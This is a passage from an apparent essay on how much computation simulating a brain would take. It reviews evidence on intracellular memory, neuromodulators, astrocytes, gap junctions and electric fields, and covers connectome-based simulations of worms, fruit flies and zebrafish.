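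The biologist Upinder Bhalla has estimated that chemical signalling performs about a million computations per second in each neuron. For the whole brain that is nearly 10^17 per second, about the top of Carlsmith's range, although one of Bhalla's computations may not equal a FLOP. This total is far below the 10^21 that comes from counting every protein as a processor.

A minority of researchers think memories are stored mainly inside cells. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has argued this for years, partly from the behaviour of insects. A foraging ant keeps track of distances and directions and combines them to find a straight path home, so it must store quantities, retrieve them and do arithmetic with them. A synaptic strength combines the effects of many experiences, and Gallistel argues that no one can recover the original quantities from it. He proposes that neurons write numbers into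 a molecule such as RNA. An RNA strand of 1,000 bases can hold 2,000 bits, so 24 strands could hold as much information as all the synaptic strengths of a neuron with 10,000 synapses.

The experimental support is thin. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues reported that single Purkinje cells in ferrets could learn to pause their firing after a set delay. The researchers stimulated the cells' input fibres directly, so the timing did not seem to come from the pattern of the input. That suggests a timer inside the cell, but a delay is only one number, and showing that cells keep a general record of experience would take much more evidence. In 2018 David Glanzman's group injected RNA from sea slugs that had received electric shocks into untrained slugs, which then reacted more strongly to touch. But a general increase in sensitivity is a crude sort of memory, and the RNA might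 have caused it without encoding anything about the shocks.

If Gallistel is right, the memory estimate has a large error and the FLOP/s estimate a small one. A neuron that read a stored number for every output spike would make only about one memory access per second. Eric Jonas, a computational neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that he had heard no convincing argument for any limit on how much state a neuron can store.

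### What the slowness of chemistry settles

The usual reply is that slow processes need few updates. Carlsmith and Marblestone both rely on this argument, and Marblestone says that complicated learning inside a synapse adds little if the synapse's strength changes slowly. The figures above support the argument for wiring and gene expression.

The reply is weaker for anything that happens at every synapse. If a program updates a variable once a second at each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, it makes as many updates as there would be spikes if every synapse received one per second, and ten times as many as there would be spikes at the lower firing rate. At ten operations per update, that takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for a process most biologists would call slow. Updating the variable once a minute would take a sixtieth of that.

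Slow changes in a synapse can also depend on fast processes. Some learning rules strengthen a synapse only if dopamine arrives within a few seconds of the activity, so the synapse must set a chemical flag that follows individual spikes and hold it until then. Marblestone raises this himself in the Open Philanthropy notes. The calcium rule is another example, because synaptic strengths drift over minutes but the timing of the calcium has to be right to within a few milliseconds. Eve Marder, a specialist on the crab's stomach circuit, warned Carlsmith that the distinction between fast and slow processes comes partly from how people run experiments and simulations, and that the two interact in the animal.

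Even where the reply holds, it applies only to operations per second. It doesn't reduce the number of stored values, as Benna and Fusi's beakers show, or help determine what they are. Engineers building a machine that only has to match human abilities can let training find values that work, as they do for artificial networks. To simulate a particular brain, they would have to measure the values. An electron microscope image shows how big a synapse is, but not which of its proteins carry phosphate groups or how many potassium channels its branch has.

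Reproducing a circuit's behavior may not require the exact values of its synapse strengths and cell properties. Astrid Prinz, Marder and a colleague simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crab circuit and found that very different combinations of these values produced almost the same rhythm. Real crabs also differ a lot in how strongly the matching neurons express their genes, but the expression levels within one crab are correlated, which suggests that each animal has its own working combination. A model built from the average values of many animals can therefore fail to reproduce their behavior. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues simulated neurons with different channel densities that all fired one spike per burst. A neuron built from the average of those densities fired three.

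## Neuromodulators, glia and signals outside synapses

Two crabs can have different numbers of ion channels and still produce the same stomach rhythm. Within one crab, a neuromodulator can change the rhythm by changing how the channels behave. The formula for the brain's computing power leaves out neuromodulators, glia, direct electrical connections between neurons, and the electric fields that neurons produce.

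### How a neuromodulator changes a neuron's response

At a fast synapse, the receptor is an ion channel that opens when neurotransmitter binds to it. Most neuromodulators, including dopamine and noradrenaline, act on receptors that are not channels. Such a receptor activates a protein inside the cell, which either acts on nearby ion channels or starts reactions that alter them, for example by attaching phosphate groups. Some types of channel then open more easily and others less easily. According to a textbook that Carlsmith cites, these effects begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

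Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −55, so an input has to raise its voltage by 15. For a steady input, the rise equals the current divided by the membrane's conductance. A current of 160 picoamperes into a membrane with a conductance of 10 nanosiemens raises the voltage by 16 millivolts, and the neuron fires. If a modulator opens potassium channels that add 2 nanosiemens, the same current raises the voltage by only 13 millivolts, and the neuron stays silent. If the modulator closes channels worth 2 nanosiemens instead, the rise is 20 millivolts. (This ignores the small shift in resting voltage that potassium channels also cause.)

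Real modulators usually change several properties at once. The review *Dopamine* lists four currents that dopamine alters in the stomach circuit of crabs and lobsters. One is the A-current, a potassium current that delays a cell's firing after inhibition ends. Another is the h-current, which inhibition turns on and which pushes the voltage back up towards threshold. Dopamine also alters the strength of the circuit's synapses and the part of the axon where spikes start.

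### One circuit, several rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons, is the crab's stomach circuit. *Analysis of the dynamics of temporal relationships of neural activities* notes that neuroscientists know how these neurons connect, which transmitters they use and how they respond to modulators. The ganglion produces a fast rhythm that controls the pylorus, the part of the stomach that filters food, and the slower gastric mill rhythm, which drives chewing.

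*Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* describes how the pyloric rhythm arises. Three pacemaker neurons fire a burst together and inhibit the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and a group of pyloric (PY) neurons. When the burst ends, the LP neuron recovers and fires, then the PY neurons do, and then the pacemakers burst again. A modulator can alter this pattern without changing the wiring. If it weakens the A-current in an inhibited neuron, that neuron recovers sooner and fires earlier in the cycle.

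When Eve Marder began her career, most neuroscientists thought a circuit's connections fixed its output, according to *Women in Neuroscience*. Her work on the ganglion showed that the same circuit produces different activity under different modulators. The gastric mill rhythm appears only under some conditions, and modulators influence which neurons take part in which rhythm. Neurons in other ganglia supply many of these modulators through their axons. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* (Hamood, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that removing this supply in wild-caught crabs slowed the pyloric rhythm within 30 minutes and changed the points in the cycle at which its neurons fired.

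Modulators also keep circuits stable. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* describes a feedback loop in lobsters in which dopamine changes one current and makes a second depend on the cell's activity. The change in the first current alters that activity, which adjusts the second current until the ratio between the two is restored. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that several modulators acting together at moderate concentrations made the rhythms of different crabs more alike. One modulator alone might push the rhythms in different directions, because crabs produce the same rhythm with different channels and synapses. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* reports that a crab's hormones adjust the effects of modulation depending on whether it has fed.

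So a complete wiring diagram of the ganglion doesn't determine which rhythm it will produce. But a program that already simulates the neurons needs only one more slowly changing number for each modulator, to adjust some values in the neurons' equations.

### What astrocytes do at synapses

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells with thousands of fine branches, called processes, that wrap around synapses. They make up perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of glia. A mouse astrocyte reaches about 100,000 synapses, and Carlsmith cites an estimate of about two million for a human one. Neighbouring astrocytes mostly cover separate regions.

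According to *ASTROGLIA*, a 2025 review, astrocytes take up glutamate within milliseconds of its release, then convert it to glutamine and return it to the neurons for reuse. Without this uptake, glutamate would linger and overexcite the receiving cells. A program that simulates a synapse with a fixed pulse shape already includes the normal effect of this uptake.

Astrocytes also respond to transmitters with a rise in calcium inside the cell. According to *Characterization of the Astrocyte Calcium Response to Norepinephrine*, the astrocyte may then release transmitters, change how quickly it takes them up, or alter ion concentrations around the neurons. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study that detected calcium responses about 120 milliseconds after neurons became active. Many other responses take seconds, and some need sustained stimulation.

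Researchers long disputed whether calcium in astrocytes affects synapses. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes*, a 2014 review, describes experiments on mouse astrocytes in which researchers either added a foreign receptor that raised calcium on demand or deleted a gene needed for most calcium rises. Neither change noticeably affected excitatory synapses in slices of hippocampus. Other researchers did see an effect when they released calcium directly inside astrocytes, so the method of stimulation seemed to matter.

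### Experiments on noradrenaline

Noradrenaline, also called norepinephrine, comes mainly from the locus coeruleus, a small group of neurons in the brainstem whose axons reach most of the brain. It mainly raises arousal. Wahis and Holt (2021), in *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*, noted that most studies had assumed it acts directly on neurons, although astrocytes also have receptors for it.

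In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated one set of axons and measured the response of the receiving neurons. Adding noradrenaline weakened the response. When they stimulated weakly enough to follow single synapses, noradrenaline made transmission fail more often but did not change the size of successful responses. Noradrenaline therefore reduced transmitter release without making the receiving neurons less sensitive.

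They then made axons from the locus coeruleus sensitive to light and triggered them with light once a second for ten minutes, a rate within these neurons' normal range. The synapses weakened modestly within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes after the light went off.

To find which cells carried the signal, Lefton and colleagues used mice in which they could delete one type of noradrenaline receptor from chosen cells. When they delivered the deleting enzyme to nearly 90 per cent of neurons on both sides of the synapse, noradrenaline still weakened transmission as usual. Noradrenaline had no effect when they delivered the enzyme to 76 per cent of the astrocytes in the area. In a DNA test, the targeted neurons had lost only 46 per cent of the intact gene, so some receptors may have survived there. But the targeted astrocytes had lost even less, 37 per cent, and the effect still disappeared.

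Astrocytes respond to noradrenaline by releasing ATP or causing its release, and enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine. The adenosine acts on receptors on axon terminals and reduces transmitter release. When Lefton and colleagues blocked those receptors or added an enzyme that destroys adenosine, noradrenaline no longer weakened the synapses. Noradrenaline also did not weaken synapses in mice that lacked the enzyme for the last step in making adenosine, although adenosine itself still did.

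Another experiment doesn't rule out a small direct effect on neurons. A protein that blocks calcium signals in astrocytes cut the calcium response to noradrenaline by about 75 per cent, and the synaptic effect fell to 21 per cent of normal. Lefton and colleagues think the remaining calcium probably explains the remaining effect, but they allow that astrocytes may produce only 70 to 80 per cent of noradrenaline's effect on the synapses, with the rest coming from its direct action on neurons. In the version published in *Science* in May 2025, they call the effect "completely independent" of noradrenaline's binding to receptors on neurons. That fits the deletion results, but the experiments cover one type of synapse in slices, with inhibition blocked by a drug. They didn't test whether noradrenaline changes the firing of neurons directly.

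Two other papers in the same issue of *Science* found that astrocytes are involved in behaviour. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (2025) examines zebrafish larvae that give up swimming when they make no progress. The fish swim in a virtual reality that makes them seem to stay in place, according to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*. Noradrenaline quickly excites their circuits, then acts through astroglia, the fish's equivalent of astrocytes, to turn on inhibitory neurons that suppress swimming.

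Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) found, in *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity*, that the fruit fly's version of noradrenaline signalling controls whether astrocytes respond to other transmitters. When astrocytes became more sensitive to dopamine, neurons that release dopamine became more active. Larvae need that activity to right themselves after being placed on their side.

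The mouse result matters a great deal for understanding the brain, because neuroscientists had attributed the effect to neurons for decades, but it changes almost nothing about the amount of computation needed. A program that weakens these synapses some seconds after noradrenaline arrives gives the same output whether the signal passes through a neuron or an astrocyte.

### A theory of memory in astrocytes

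Some theorists think astrocytes may store information of their own. In *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) start from the Hopfield network, a simple memory model that recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. In their version, an astrocyte process surrounds every synapse. Calcium in the process rises and falls with the synapse's activity, affects the synapse's strength, and passes to other processes through links of adjustable strength.

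When the synapses and astrocyte have settled, the strength of the connection between neurons i and j is

gᵢⱼ = Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗ φₖ φₗ, summed over all k and l

where φ is a neuron's activity and T is the strength of the link between the process at synapse i–j and the process at synapse k–l. In an ordinary Hopfield network gᵢⱼ would be a fixed number. Here it depends on what other pairs of neurons are doing, so the astrocyte in effect joins four neurons in one synapse.

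Ignoring constant factors, a Hopfield network of N neurons stores about N patterns, and adding an astrocyte raises this to about N³. Kozachkov and colleagues count the neurons, synapses and astrocyte processes as computing units, about N² in all, so the network stores about N patterns per unit. In an earlier design that added neurons instead of an astrocyte, the number of patterns per unit stayed constant as the network grew.

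The advantage disappears if one counts the links too. A network of 1,000 neurons would store about 10^9 patterns of 1,000 bits each, or 10^12 bits, but each of its million processes would need a separate adjustable link to every other, which makes 10^12 links. An ordinary Hopfield network of the same size stores about 10^6 bits in 10^6 weights, so both store roughly one bit per adjustable number. Kozachkov and colleagues themselves state that storing K patterns in a network of N neurons takes about K/N links per process, and they leave the number of links in real astrocytes to future experiments.

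An astrocyte probably has far fewer independent links than this, because calcium that diffuses along its branches reaches nearby processes first and affects distant ones only through those in between. If each process has only a few links, the theory predicts storage of about N patterns, no better than a Hopfield network. Astrocytes could move some other molecule more selectively, but nobody has shown that they store memories this way.

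Kozachkov and colleagues tested the design only in simulations. One network stored 25 small photographs and recovered the ones they tested. Another learned to fill in images with about 40 per cent of the pixels masked. The researchers predict that blocking the movement of calcium inside astrocytes would badly impair recall. Their analysis identifies the patterns a network settles into, which are the same however fast its parts work. The time it takes to settle does depend on their speed. If recall had to wait for calcium changes lasting seconds, it would be too slow for recognising an object at a glance.

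The theory also connects astrocytes to transformers. When Kozachkov and colleagues set every link to the same strength, the network's settled state approximated self-attention, which a transformer uses to weigh how relevant each part of its input is to every other part. Attention divides each relevance score by the total of all the scores, and an astrocyte could supply that total because it pools signals from many synapses. This version is more biologically plausible because it needs no detailed links. It shows that a circuit of neurons and astrocytes could do something similar to attention, but not that brains do.

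### Gap junctions and electric fields

Some neurons connect directly through gap junctions, channels that let ions flow from one cell into the next. These junctions pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, often in both directions, and transmit voltage changes too small to cause a spike. In 1999 two groups recorded from pairs of connected inhibitory neurons in rodent cortex and found that a voltage change in one cell typically caused a change less than a tenth as large in the other.

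Gap junctions matter to some circuits. In the mouse retina, a network of neurons connected by them consistently signals the position of a moving object's leading edge, whatever the object's speed. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist, told Carlsmith that gap junctions should be easy to model because they are roughly linear and have no delay. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating a worm's nervous system, thought they could make a network's behaviour nearly chaotic and therefore harder to simplify.

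Gap junctions are rarer than chemical synapses, but each may need more computation. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large simulations of the brain, told Carlsmith that a program has to update a gap junction at every time-step but a chemical synapse only when a spike arrives. At a thousand time-steps per second and one spike per second at each synapse, one gap junction needs as many updates as a thousand chemical synapses.

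Neurons also affect one another through the electric fields around them. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found that fields outside a neuron changed the voltage at its cell body by less than 0.5 millivolts, a thirtieth of the 15 millivolts between rest and threshold. A change this small can't make a resting neuron fire, but it can shift the timing of a spike in a neuron already close to threshold, and slow fields strongly influenced spike times in their experiments. In 2019 Chiang and colleagues reported that a slow wave of activity could cross between two separate pieces of hippocampus, but not when they cancelled the field.

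It is unclear whether electric fields matter in a healthy brain. A neuron in a brain slice receives little other input, but in a living animal hundreds of synaptic currents arrive along its dendrites and could mask such a small effect. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that electric fields are very unlikely to be important for processing information.

### Whether slow signals are cheap to compute

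Carlsmith concludes that none of these signals adds much to the brain's total computing power. He argues that each is slower than ordinary signalling between neurons, less precise about which cells it reaches, rarer, or less clearly involved in the brain's tasks. Neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that many neurons release, can for example spread for hundreds of micrometres and last for minutes. One estimate for a group of nerve terminals puts their release at about one packet for every 400 spikes. For glia he also points to energy use, since one study estimates that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. If glia did most of the computing, he would expect the brain to have more of them and use more energy on them.

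The table below checks the argument with rough arithmetic. It assumes that a program updates slow signals ten times a second and fast ones a thousand times, and that the brain has 50 modulators, 20 billion astrocytes and one gap junction for every 1,000 chemical synapses. These assumptions are guesses, chosen to show roughly how much computation each kind of signal would need.

| Signal | What the program tracks | FLOP/s |
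|---|---|---|
| Modulators | Concentrations in cubes 0.1 mm wide | 10^13 |
| Modulators | Concentrations in cubes 0.01 mm wide | 10^16 |
| Modulators | Their effects on 10 properties of every neuron | 9 × 10^14 |
| Astrocytes | One calcium level per cell | 2 × 10^12 |
| Astrocytes | One calcium level per synapse | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Astrocytes | A separate link between every two synapses in a cell's territory | 10^19 to 10^21 |
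| Gap junctions | The current through each | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Electric fields | The field in cubes 0.1 mm wide and its effect on each neuron | 10^14 |

Most rows in the table fall within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which supports his conclusion. Spatial detail adds more computation than speed does. Tracking calcium at each synapse takes thousands of times more computation than tracking one level per cell at the same slow update rate. The high estimate for astrocytes assumes that they store information exactly as Kozachkov and colleagues propose, which would also require 5,000 to 50,000 stored numbers for every synapse in the brain, compared with one in a basic estimate. If calcium only diffuses along the astrocytes' branches, the lower figures apply.

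Signals inside axons could be a bigger problem. Some neurons release transmitter continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage, so a program simulating them would have to update their synapses at every time-step. The stomatogastric ganglion and early stages of sensory systems contain such neurons. If every synapse in the human brain worked this way, one operation per synapse per millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. It is unlikely that all synapses do, because small voltage changes fade along an axon before they reach distant terminals, but nobody knows how many human synapses they reach.

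Slow signals can also increase the computation needed to simulate fast ones. For example, a model without an A-current can't directly represent a modulator that changes that current. One solution is to simulate the ion channels with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which takes about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Another, which takes less computation, is to let modulators shift the parameters of a simpler model. Eugene Izhikevich's two-equation model reproduces many known firing patterns with four parameters and takes 13 FLOPs to simulate one neuron for a millisecond.

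The compact networks that copy a neuron's behaviour could take modulator levels as extra inputs. Connecting ten levels to the 40 hidden units of the Branch-ELM neuron would add 400 weights to its 8,000, and because the levels change slowly, the program would rarely need to recompute their contribution. The training data would be harder to obtain, since a network trained on one mixture of modulators may fail on another. The data would have to cover the mixtures that a living brain produces.

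Carlsmith grants that he mainly defers to neuroscientists, most of whom treat these signals as secondary, and that their view may reflect outdated assumptions or the limits of their instruments. The noradrenaline experiments give some support to this concern, since researchers attributed the effect to neurons before they could delete receptors from one type of cell at a time. Similar discoveries could follow for other modulators, but they would change the estimate much only if they revealed many signals with separate values at each synapse or between pairs of synapses.

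A signal can be important even if simulating it takes little computation. The zebrafish larva's decision to stop swimming depends on a signal that a program could represent with a few slowly changing numbers, and a simulation without them would presumably keep swimming. Working out what to compute is also difficult. Fifty modulators, each able to change ten properties in each of 3,000 types of cell, would have 1.5 million possible effects, before counting the ways modulators alter one another's effects. Researchers have studied the stomatogastric ganglion, which has fewer than 30 neurons in most animals, for about half a century and are still working out how its modulators combine.

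How hard the ganglion is to model depends on the purpose. Carlsmith suggests that a program could reproduce its rhythms without modeling any neurons, and a timer with a few settings might be enough. Predicting how an untested mixture of modulators will affect a particular crab requires knowing the channel properties and receptors of its neurons, which the wiring diagram does not record.

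## Tests on whole nervous systems

A wiring map of an animal's brain can be used to test directly which details a simulation can leave out. If a simulation built from the map and point neurons predicts what the animal does, then the details it omits, such as dendritic spikes and neuromodulators, can't have mattered much to that behaviour. If it fails, the modellers left out something important or guessed it wrongly, but the failure alone doesn't show what.

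Computing power is no obstacle to this test in small animals. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. If simulating each one took as much computation as the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2021 to copy a rat neuron, simulating all of them would take about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is roughly 6 per cent of what the gaming card in Byrnes's example can do.

### Why the worm's map has not been enough

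In 1986 White and colleagues published a map of the worm's nervous system, traced by hand from electron microscope images of several worms. The map included about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of attempts to copy brains in software (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Worms of the same age can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

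An electron microscope shows where one neuron contacts another and how large the contact is, but often not whether the connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is or how quickly it acts. Most neurons in the worm *C. elegans* also seem to signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, so the integrate-and-fire model doesn't suit them. In 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described a wiring diagram as probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

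Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated the worm's neurons one at a time to measure what the diagram leaves out (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). They bred worms whose neurons all contained a light-sensitive protein system and an indicator that glows when calcium rises. They immobilised each worm, triggered one neuron every 30 seconds with a focused laser, and filmed the rest of the head. Across 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent of those tested, the second neuron responded to the first consistently enough to count as functionally connected.

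A signal can reach a neuron by indirect routes, so these results can't be compared directly with the list of synapses. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the experiment. Their model took the strength of each connection from the map, its sign from gene expression, and its timing from common assumptions. Pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did respond more strongly on average, so the map does contain information about function. But the model predicted the sizes of the responses so badly that predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate (R² was below zero). Many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

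Next, they used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every wired connection, without adding new ones. The fit improved but stayed poor, so wrong guesses about strength and sign can't fully explain the mismatch. Either the model's equations were too simple or some signals travelled by routes the map doesn't show.

Neuropeptides and other chemicals that neurons release outside synapses carried some of the signals. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* that disrupts this release. Fewer pairs were functionally connected in the mutants, and the wiring map predicted their responses somewhat better. In ordinary worms, the neuron RID made many neurons respond, although it has only a few weak outgoing connections. Three of the cell types responded strongly even though the model predicted they would not. Their responses were weak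 or absent in the mutants, and all three have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in mutants, making them candidates for purely chemical signalling outside synapses. These pairs are only 4 per cent of the 1,310 functional connections, but that probably underestimates how common such signalling is, because the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. The map still predicted the mutants' responses badly, so much of the mismatch must have other causes. Responses also varied a good deal between trials and between worms, perhaps because the worms' internal state changed.

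The signals sent outside synapses were about as fast as the other functional connections. That weakens Carlsmith's argument that such signals are slow, at least for worms, although Randi and colleagues note that diffusion may work unusually well in such a small animal. Simulating the signals would still be easy, because a program could treat each as an extra connection, and 302 neurons have only about 91,000 possible connections.

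The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the map did. But the worms in the main experiment were less healthy than wild ones. They crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second before the researchers immobilised them, compared with the usual 0.15. Activating one neuron at a time doesn't test what happens when two inputs reach a cell together, so the experiment shows that the map is incomplete, but not whether the worm's neurons combine their inputs in complicated ways.

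### Simulated worms

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the entire worm *C. elegans*, from ion channels to behaviour. Researchers had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated the rest from related channels in other animals. By 2018 the simulated worm could crawl, but the simulated nervous system drove the body without receiving sensory signals from it.

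Zhao and colleagues added sensory feedback in 2024. Their model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, in compartments less than two micrometres long. It drives a body with 96 muscles, and the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical source as a real one does. They checked the model against electrical recordings for five neurons. They set the properties of the others by functional group, and used an optimisation routine to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings. They didn't strictly require each synapse to match the transmitter that the real neuron uses. So BAAIWorm shows that some combination of values can produce the zigzag, but not that the wiring map determines it.

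Zhao and colleagues also tried removing parts of the model. Without the neurons' branches, its activity was disrupted and the worm moved forward less well. This is weak evidence that a neuron's shape matters, because the optimisation had set the synapses with the branches in place, so removing the branches would probably have disrupted the model even if shape didn't matter. A fairer test would readjust the synapses after removing the branches.

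More recently, researchers have tried fitting smaller networks to data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulates a core set of neurons one at a time and compares the simulated responses with measured ones. Without stimulation, the network settles into a state that favours forward movement.

In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks predicted neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, at the rate errors fell as the data grew, predicting 180 time-steps instead of about 20 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Nobody has that many recordings, though many laboratories have the computers to train on them.

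### A fly brain made of point neurons

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has far more neurons than the worm, and simple models have done better on it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain as integrate-and-fire point neurons, along with the 50 million synapses between them. They used the wiring map to set which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and software that predicts each neuron's transmitter to set whether it excites or inhibits others. Every neuron had the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, which came from earlier studies of flies.

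That left one number to fit, the strength of a single synapse. The researchers set it to 0.275 millivolts so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. In their equations, a synapse's input changes the receiving neuron's voltage gradually, so a spike through one synapse raises that voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 synapses must deliver spikes at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

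Without any training, the model predicted much about feeding. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. In the simulation, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. The result also depended on the wiring. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, whereas it did so in every simulation with the correct strengths.

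For a broader test, they activated 106 types of neuron with light in living flies and checked whether the proboscis extended. The table compares the results with the model's predictions when the same cells were stimulated 50 times a second in simulation.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

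The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. However, only 14 types caused any extension, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The model's ten correct positive predictions are more impressive. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent without this screen.

Some of the correct predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed both. The model also worked on a second behaviour, cleaning the antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell in that circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The synapse counts alone suggest that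 both groups would activate the cell, but in the simulation only the first did so strongly, and calcium imaging showed the same in flies. The second group seems to excite inhibitory neurons that cancel its direct effect, although nobody has tested that explanation in a fly.

This is good evidence that a model can leave out dendrites and still predict which neurons drive a simple behaviour, but weaker evidence about how much computation the neurons do. Most of the tests had a yes-or-no outcome and involved a short path from a sense organ to a movement, so small errors in how the model combines a cell's inputs may not change the result. Shiu and colleagues say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The tests also don't cover walking, flight, courtship or learning. In a separate study, Sapkal and colleagues used the model to help find neurons that make a fly stop walking,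 but stopping is also a simple output.

The model's known failures come from what it leaves out. Its neurons fire only when something drives them, so inhibiting one has no effect when the rest of the network is quiet. This probably explains why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by silencing another inhibitory cell. The model also wrongly predicted that the cell type Usnea would play no part in feeding. When Shiu and colleagues reduced the activity in Usnea cells of a gene needed to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea acts through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include. It also omits gap junctions and the fly's internal state.

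The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests were different. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in every pair they measured, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked which neurons could trigger a particular movement. The worm's map might have done reasonably well at identifying such neurons, and the fly model might do badly at predicting response sizes. Nobody has measured an equivalent atlas for the whole fly brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the map to decide which pairs to test. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs share a synapse, so testing only those would cut the number of measurements by a factor of about 10,000. This relies on unconnected neurons having little direct effect on each other, which the worm's peptide signals give reason to doubt. Pospisil and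 colleagues also find that the fly's modelled activity divides into small, nearly independent groups of neurons. If real activity does too, a model could predict feeding and grooming correctly and still be wrong about much of the brain.

### Training a model of the fly's eye

Training the model on a task is another way to fill in what the map omits. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. That part is made of repeating columns, so they mapped a small region in detail and copied it across 721 columns, giving about 45,000 neurons. Each model neuron is a single point without dendrites, and it transmits a graded voltage instead of spikes.

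The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each, and gene-expression data supplied whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Lappalainen and colleagues then fitted the time constant and resting voltage of each cell type, and the strength of a synapse between each pair of types. They showed the network an animated film and adjusted these parameters until its output gave the direction and speed of movement at each point in the picture. They did not fit the network to recordings of fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues put the number of free parameters at 734, which is very small for 45,000 neurons because all cells of a type share the same values.

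The network's neurons reproduced known features of the fly's visual system. Some responded more to increases in light and others to decreases, and two cell types, T4 and T5, responded to particular directions of movement. Changing which synapses were excitatory or inhibitory, or changing the structure of the wiring, made these results much worse. So a wiring map and a task together can determine a good deal about neurons that nobody has recorded. The method needs a part of the brain whose function is already known, and the final estimate of movement came from an added artificial network with no counterpart in the fly. The model also covered only vision, not behaviour.

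Later work has begun to connect such models to bodies. NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body, used Lappalainen and colleagues' network in 2024 to follow another fly by sight. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated body with 67 segments that walks, flies and makes rapid turns. An artificial network trained partly by imitating real flies controls it, so its flying does not test the fly's wiring. The same year, Berg and colleagues released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, about 166,000 neurons. It includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings, which was missing from the map Shiu and colleagues used. A future model could follow signals from the eyes to the legs.

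From the oxygen a fly's brain consumes, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that its neurons can fire at most about four times a second on average. Multiplying that rate by the fly's 50 million synapses gives at most about 2 × 10^8 operations per second, roughly twice what a personal computer could do in 1997. No one has simulated a whole fly, but the reason is not a shortage of computing power.

The larval zebrafish, whose brain has about 100,000 neurons, may be the first vertebrate to allow a similar test. The 2025 data set ZAPBench contains two hours of activity from about 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected a wiring map of that fish within about a year. Modellers could then build a simulation from the wiring map and check it against the activity recorded from the same fish.

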